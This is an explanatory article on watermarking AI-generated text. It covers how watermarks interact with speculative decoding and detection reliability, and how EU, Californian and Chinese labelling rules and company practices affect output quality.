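Writing four answers instead of one takes about four times the computation. The watermark adds almost no computation, since calculating a few keyed numbers takes far less work than running a large model. Sander and colleagues measured a sampling overhead of at most 0.3% for TextSeal and found it three times as fast as SynthID-Text. Anthropic reports a negligible effect on Claude's speed and no change in price, because the watermark adds no tokens.

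A watermark can slow a service down in a less obvious way, by interfering with a technique called speculative decoding. A large model normally has to run once for every token. Speculative decoding lets a small, fast model guess ahead:

1. The small model drafts the next few tokens, perhaps four.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities for all of these positions in a single run, which takes about as long as it would for one token.
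3. The program goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token the probability P and the small model gave it Q, the program accepts the token with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model had underrated, in proportion to P − Q.

Suppose the large model gives "grey", "overcast" and "windy" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the small model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The small model drafts "grey" 60% of the time, and the program accepts it five times out of six, so it keeps "grey" 50% of the time. The program always accepts the other two words. In the remaining 10% of cases, it replaces "grey" with "windy", the only word that the small model gives too low a probability, which raises "windy" to 20%. The result has exactly the large model's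 distribution, so this technique doesn't lower quality either.

The program accepts 90% of drafted tokens here. In general, the acceptance rate is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions, and no method that preserves the large model's distribution can do better. If the rate is a at every position and the small model drafts four tokens at a time, each run of the large model yields on average

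$$\frac{1-a^5}{1-a}$$

tokens, including the replacement or, if the whole draft survives, one additional token. That is 4.1 tokens at a = 0.9 and 3.4 at a = 0.8.

A watermark complicates this because the final token has to depend on the key. One solution is to run Aaronson's race for both models with the same keyed numbers and accept the draft only if both races have the same winner. The text is then exactly what the large model would have written under that key. But the races have the same winner only 87.3% of the time in this example, so each run produces 3.9 tokens instead of 4.1.

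The provider could instead mark the small model's draft and accept or reject it in the ordinary way. This keeps the 90% rate. But whether "grey" is kept now depends on an ordinary random number, so the key no longer determines the final word, and the text contains less evidence of the watermark.

Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that no single method can both preserve the watermark and reach the highest possible acceptance rate for every pair of models. They counted a watermark as preserved only if the final token has exactly the distribution that the watermark prescribes for the large model under each key. Their theorem seemed to mean that a provider had to accept either slower generation or a weaker watermark.

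He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, change the standard. They argue that a detector doesn't need the text to follow a particular prescribed distribution. It only needs the text to depend on the key. So they measure strength by degree, as

$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta\left[\sum_w P_\zeta(w)\,\ln\frac{P_\zeta(w)}{P(w)}\right],$$

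where ζ stands for the keyed random numbers, P(w) is the large model's probability for token w, and P_ζ(w) is the token's probability once those numbers are known. For a distortion-free scheme, this is the mutual information between the token and the key, which reaches its maximum, the token's entropy, only when the keyed numbers fully determine the token.

Measuring a watermark's strength by degree, rather than only as intact or not, lets a provider look for the strongest watermark at any given acceptance rate. He and colleagues work out this trade-off between strength and acceptance rate for Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text, then remove it with a small change. The program still accepts the draft with probability P/Q, but it decides using a keyed number instead of an ordinary random one. All the randomness then comes from the key, so the watermark reaches full strength while the acceptance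 rate stays at its maximum.

The table applies all this to the three-word example. The choice has 1.49 bits of entropy.

| Method | Drafted tokens accepted | Tokens per run of the large model | Share of the entropy that the key determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 90% | 4.1 | 0% |
| Both models run Aaronson's race, accept if they agree | 87.3% | 3.9 | 100% |
| Marked draft, ordinary acceptance | 90% | 4.1 | 74% |
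| Marked draft, keyed acceptance | 90% | 4.1 | 100% |

Hu and Huang's theorem still holds, because the last method doesn't reproduce the distribution that Aaronson's rule gives for the large model under each key. The text it produces is different but depends just as strongly on the key, so the difference doesn't matter to a provider who only wants to detect the mark.

Keyed acceptance can improve detection enough to be worthwhile. He and colleagues prove that an ideal detector, which knows the model's probabilities, can reach a false-positive rate of α with about ln(1/α)/s tokens, where s is the watermark's average strength in nats per token. For one false positive in 100,000, it would need roughly 15 tokens with ordinary acceptance and 11 with keyed acceptance if every token were like the one in the example. Practical detectors need much longer texts. In the paper's experiments, keyed acceptance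 also made the watermark easier to detect without reducing the acceptance rate.

But a watermark at full strength reduces variety, because the key then determines the whole answer to a prompt, as it does under Aaronson's original rule. The table doesn't show this loss. Ordinary acceptance wastes evidence, but it leaves some private randomness in the answer.

TextSeal, Meta's solution, keeps some of that randomness. The small model drafts with one key, and when the program rejects a drafted token, it draws the replacement with a second key. Sander and colleagues point out that the acceptance rate then replaces the coin toss that otherwise chooses between the keys. The same arrangement works for large models that predict several tokens ahead by themselves. The detector still averages the scores from both keys, but it can weight one more heavily.

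This arrangement weakens the watermark less when more of the small model's tokens are accepted. If 80% of the final tokens come from the small model and the detector weights the two keys 80 to 20, the text has to be about 1.5 times as long as with a single key to be detected equally reliably. With equal weights, it has to be twice as long, whatever the acceptance rate. Sander and colleagues still suggest equal weights as the default, because the acceptance rate varies with the subject and the pair of models, and whoever checks a text may not know the rate.

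## Can legal duties to mark AI output be met without loss of quality?

European law requires companies to mark what their AI systems produce, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider can therefore use a watermark that keeps each answer as good as before on average, and accept that the detector will miss many short, predictable or edited texts. Quality would begin to fall if regulators required reliable detection of those texts too. The current rules don't require this, but they don't protect the quality of the output either.

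### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the limitations of each type of content, the costs of implementation and the state of the art. The article doesn't mention the quality of the output. A provider could argue that worse writing is a cost of implementation, but the article leaves this open.

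The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market from that date. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output.

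Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Garina explains that draft guidelines from May 2026 put spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion in this category. Article 50(4) separately requires those who publish AI output to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

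### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

The Code of Practice of June 2026 gives practical instructions for meeting the four tests. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to prove that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will each assess them. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for providers.

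For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, the Code usually requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text in a chat window or on a web page needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark.

The European Commission's Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-positive rate. Its four tests work as follows:

- **Effectiveness** means that people can get a detection result and understand it. The Code attaches no number to this.
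- **Reliability** means low error rates on unedited content, which providers must measure for different lengths and subjects.
- **Robustness** means that detection continues to work after ordinary changes. For text these include synonyms, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Providers must also test deliberate removal and forgery.
- **Interoperability** means that someone can check content without knowing which company's system made it. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to provide a first solution.

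Until the field agrees on common benchmarks, each company tests its marking with its own methods, and the authorities can review the results. The Code's phrase "quality requirements" refers to these four properties of the marking, not to the quality of the text or picture.

The Code's only condition on the output is that people must not be able to perceive the watermark. This limits visible damage to a picture but does little to protect the quality of text, because a reader can't recognise a red-green watermark from one answer even if it has made the answer worse. The Code therefore allows providers to use a watermark that lowers quality without measuring the loss, and their main reason to avoid one is commercial.

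The rules require providers to offer detection free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. If the public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector. But because text detectors are less reliable, a provider may restrict them to verified users with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until better methods become standard.

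### Why no method passes all four tests

Two reviews compared marking methods with the Act's requirements, and both found that no method meets all of them. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) sorts watermarks by whether they are added during training, to the finished weights, to the token probabilities or during token sampling. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study commissioned by the European Commission, also covers metadata, logging and software that recognises unmarked AI text.

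Puccetti found that the methods come close to meeting each requirement separately. The requirements conflict when a provider wants a mark that is both hard to remove and hard to forge. A watermark that survives the replacement of ten words will also survive when the new words make harmless advice dangerous, and a reader may then blame the provider. A digital signature exposes any such change, but it is easy to remove. Combining the two doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the signature, alter the text and leave the watermark in place.

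Lowering the quality of the output wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a stronger watermark survives more edits, including malicious ones. Interoperability doesn't depend on the strength of the mark. Puccetti concludes that no method can achieve it unless providers agree with each other and with the authorities. The failure to find a method that passes every test is therefore not evidence that compliance must make the text worse.

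The two reviews also define the four terms slightly differently from the Code. Puccetti takes effectiveness to mean how well a method separates AI text from human text, which the Code treats as part of reliability. His definition of reliability includes resistance to forgery, which the Code puts under robustness. A company could therefore pass or fail a test depending on which definitions the test uses.

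Puccetti found that the methods "do not significantly lower the text quality" and need little computation compared with generating the text. This agrees with the companies' tests, but it doesn't show that every watermark is harmless, because it is a broad judgement about all the methods in the study, including metadata and logging, which don't affect the words. Puccetti treats quality as an additional property, outside the Act's requirements. Souverain instead uses measurements of the model's quality to interpret the requirements themselves, which would give regulators a reason to ask for those measurements.

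Puccetti suggests metadata for sensitive documents such as AI-written medical reports, and watermarks combined with metadata for general-purpose text. The Code normally requires a watermark in medical reports of at least 200 tokens too, so a hospital's supplier can't rely on signed metadata alone. This makes the choice of watermark more important, because a wrong drug name does more harm than awkward wording.

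Souverain recommends more research on watermarks built deep into the model's architecture. These might be harder for a user to switch off, but existing methods for open-weight models have to change the model's probabilities, and they have generally lowered quality more than a distortion-free sampling rule.

### Where the duty meets the technical limits

The table shows how a provider can meet the duty in the four hardest cases without distorting the average answer.

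| Case | What the Code asks | Technical limit | Way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | No watermark below 200 tokens | Too little evidence to detect a mark | Leave the text unmarked |
| Predictable text | A watermark from 200 tokens upwards | Halving the entropy quadruples the length needed | Mark it and document the low detection rate |
| Edited text | Detection after common edits, as far as feasible | No mark survives unlimited edits that preserve quality | Test common edits and follow the state of the art |
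| Open-weight models | Marked output from systems built on them | Users control the sampling | Apply the watermark in the service that runs the model |

The Code's limit of 200 tokens reflects what current methods can detect with "at least a basic level of reliability". OpenAI's detector still missed about one in five unedited psychology passages of that length.

Length is a crude way to decide which texts must carry a watermark, because detection depends on entropy. Under Aaronson's rule, 200 tokens are enough for a 50% chance of detection at a 1% false-positive rate if they average about 0.37 bits of entropy each. Much ordinary prose has more. A 200-token program averaging 0.07 bits per token might be detected only 3% of the time. Yet the Code requires a watermark in that program and would exempt a 190-token poem, which could be much easier to mark.

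A provider that marks the program with a distortion-free scheme still complies with the instruction to apply a watermark, without lowering the average quality of its programs. The risk to quality comes from the reliability test. If an authority demanded a 90% detection rate for every kind of text over 200 tokens, the provider would have to push the model towards words it would otherwise rarely choose. The Act refers to the limitations of different types of content, which is a good argument against such a demand.

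Edited text creates the same pressure, because the Code lists word substitution as an ordinary change, and it quickly weakens OpenAI's mark. A company could make its mark more robust by having the key determine more of each word choice, which makes repeated answers more alike, or by favouring some words more strongly, which can introduce errors. Newer schemes have gained some robustness without either drawback, so a rule that follows the state of the art may become stricter without making the text worse. But no authority could reasonably require a mark that survives every good paraphrase, because no such mark exists under the assumptions of the impossibility theorem.

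Open-weight models hinder legal compliance less than they hinder detection. The duty applies to providers of AI systems, such as chatbots, not to companies that only publish a model. The Code encourages model developers to build in watermarking, but anyone who offers a chatbot built on public weights controls the sampling and can apply a distortion-free watermark on their own servers. The output then loses no more quality than Claude's or Gemini's. Someone who runs the same model at home can leave the watermark out, and marking the weights in advance to prevent this would lower quality for everyone who uses them.

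### Many detectors and many keys

Interoperability affects quality indirectly. One of the Code's options is a standard way to send a text to several companies' detectors. This doesn't alter the text, but every additional detector is another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1%, at least one will flag an unmarked text 18% of the time. To bring the combined rate back to about 1%, each detector would need a rate of 0.05%, which requires about 4.3 more bits of evidence. The companies could get this from slightly longer texts, or from a stronger signal with some loss of variety or accuracy.

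Another option is a public "signpost", a mark in the content that shows which detector to use, so that not every detector has to examine every text. Pictures have plenty of room for a second mark. In text, the signpost and the main watermark would have to share the same limited randomness, and anyone able to read the signpost could work out how to remove it. Sending each text to several detectors therefore seems safer.

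The Code also requires that a new detector recognise content marked under the old one. A provider can change its key regularly, so that an unlucky key doesn't keep producing the same bad answer for years, but it has to keep the old keys. With a new key every day, the detector would have 365 to try after a year, and a text would need about 8.5 more bits of evidence than with one key. That increase is modest for a long answer but serious for one near the 200-token limit.

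### How the companies comply

The main difference between the companies is how much choice users have. The table compares the three whose arrangements are best documented.

| Company | Which text carries a mark | Who can use the text detector | Other media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Signed metadata on supported files, with a free public checker |
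| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users; optional for API customers worldwide | Researchers first | SynthID in images and audio, with a public checker |
| Google | Gemini text | Not part of the public detector | SynthID in images, video and audio, with a public detector |

Anthropic applies its watermark in its own products and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has also added watermarks to models released before August 2026. The mark doesn't identify the customer or the prompt, according to InfoQ (2026). Omitting this information protects privacy and helps detection, since a mark that distinguished among many customers would need more entropy.

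OpenAI automatically marks text only in the EU. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that this marking covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, while businesses that use the models through the API (the interface for software developers) choose whether to turn it on. API customers worldwide have this option, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. A business that sells its own AI system in the EU still has a legal duty to mark its output if it leaves the option off. Wilson Sonsini notes that a company may rely on marking by the supplier of its model but remains responsible for compliance.

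OpenAI is cautious about marking text because it considers text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". It has moved faster with other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that first checked images and, since July 2026, has also checked audio.

Google had put SynthID-Text into Gemini well before the duty began. Kohli explains that Google's public detector covers content from Google and some partners. But according to GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), it accepts images, video and audio, not text. Mistral, which developed the Keyrings method, has signed the Code and so taken on the same commitments to mark text and provide a detector.

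OpenAI's approach protects the users most exposed to a loss of variety. A developer outside the EU who generates a hundred solutions to a coding problem and keeps the best can leave the watermark off. With Claude, the variety of those solutions depends on how much private randomness Anthropic's settings preserve, which the company hasn't disclosed.

An optional watermark also makes independent testing easier. Researchers can send the same prompts to the same OpenAI model with the watermark on and off, and compare the average quality and variety of the answers. They can't do this with a current Claude model if every answer carries a mark, so the best evidence about quality may come from OpenAI's models.

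### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act does not require providers to mark text, so it poses no problem for text quality. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and, under a 2025 amendment, takes effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable.

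California's law requires more information than the EU's, but only in media that have room for it. Signed metadata can hold all of this information without changing a pixel. A text watermark could not easily do so, because distinguishing among a billion items takes 30 bits for the identifier alone, about twice what an ideal detector needs to recognise an ordinary mark reliably. California also requires the disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove where feasible, which would be hard to achieve with metadata alone.

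China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. They combine visible labels with hidden ones. For the visible label, a chatbot can show a notice next to the conversation or put a label at the beginning or end of the text. The hidden label goes into a file's metadata, where it states that AI made the content, identifies the provider responsible and gives a reference number. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

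A visible notice does not change the model's choice of words, but it can be annoying, and anyone who copies the text can omit it. The Chinese rules require online platforms to look for the metadata and label content accordingly. The rules also let a user ask for a file without the visible label, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

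Neither law strictly requires a company to change how its model writes. The EU's law lets a company propose a method other than watermarking, but the Code rules out logging on its own and treats metadata as impossible in free-form text. In practice, a provider that wants a predictable route to compliance in Europe has to watermark its text.

### The arguments over the mandate

The European Commission justifies the marking duty by the risk of deception and manipulation. There is also an economic argument for making marking compulsory, because no provider gains by refusing if every provider in the market has to mark its text. Competition was one reason OpenAI never used its 2022 watermark prototype, and its decision to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU first suggests that the law prompted the change.

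This argument is weaker outside the large companies. A person who wants unmarked text can rewrite a marked answer or use an open-weight model, so the duty mainly affects people who weren't trying to hide anything. A watermark can still help to filter training data or find text that people copied unchanged, but it is poor evidence against someone who takes care to hide their use of AI.

Some critics think the wrong people's text will be marked. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) objects that Claude's watermark covers even a grammar correction, which the Act exempts, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor takes responsibility. But this confuses the provider's hidden mark with the publisher's visible label. The newspaper's article still carries the hidden mark if Claude wrote it. In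 a lightly corrected email, the original determines almost every word, so the detector will usually find very little of the mark.

Heavier editing by AI is a fairer concern. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that the signal grows as the tool rewrites more of the text, so the detector could flag a passage that is still mostly human. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, answers that the Act doesn't forbid marks on assisted writing and that it is reasonable not to separate assisted from generated writing at scale. The mark is legal, but a teacher or employer who treats it as proof of AI authorship will sometimes wrongly accuse someone who wrote most of the text.

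ArentFox Schiff also objects that only the company with the key can run the test, so writers can't check their own work. The Code permits this restriction for text, and for now there is a good technical reason for it. A detector open to everyone would make the mark easier to remove, and people with no training in interpreting its mistakes would be exposed to them. But the restriction means that ordinary users bear any drawbacks of the watermark while others get most of the benefit.

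The firm's main criticism is that a text watermark makes wording less precise, when the model should choose the word that best fits the meaning and tone. Like Gruber's similar objection, this is wrong about the average answer from a distortion-free watermark. The criticism would apply to a red-green watermark, which the Code would also allow a provider to use to comply.
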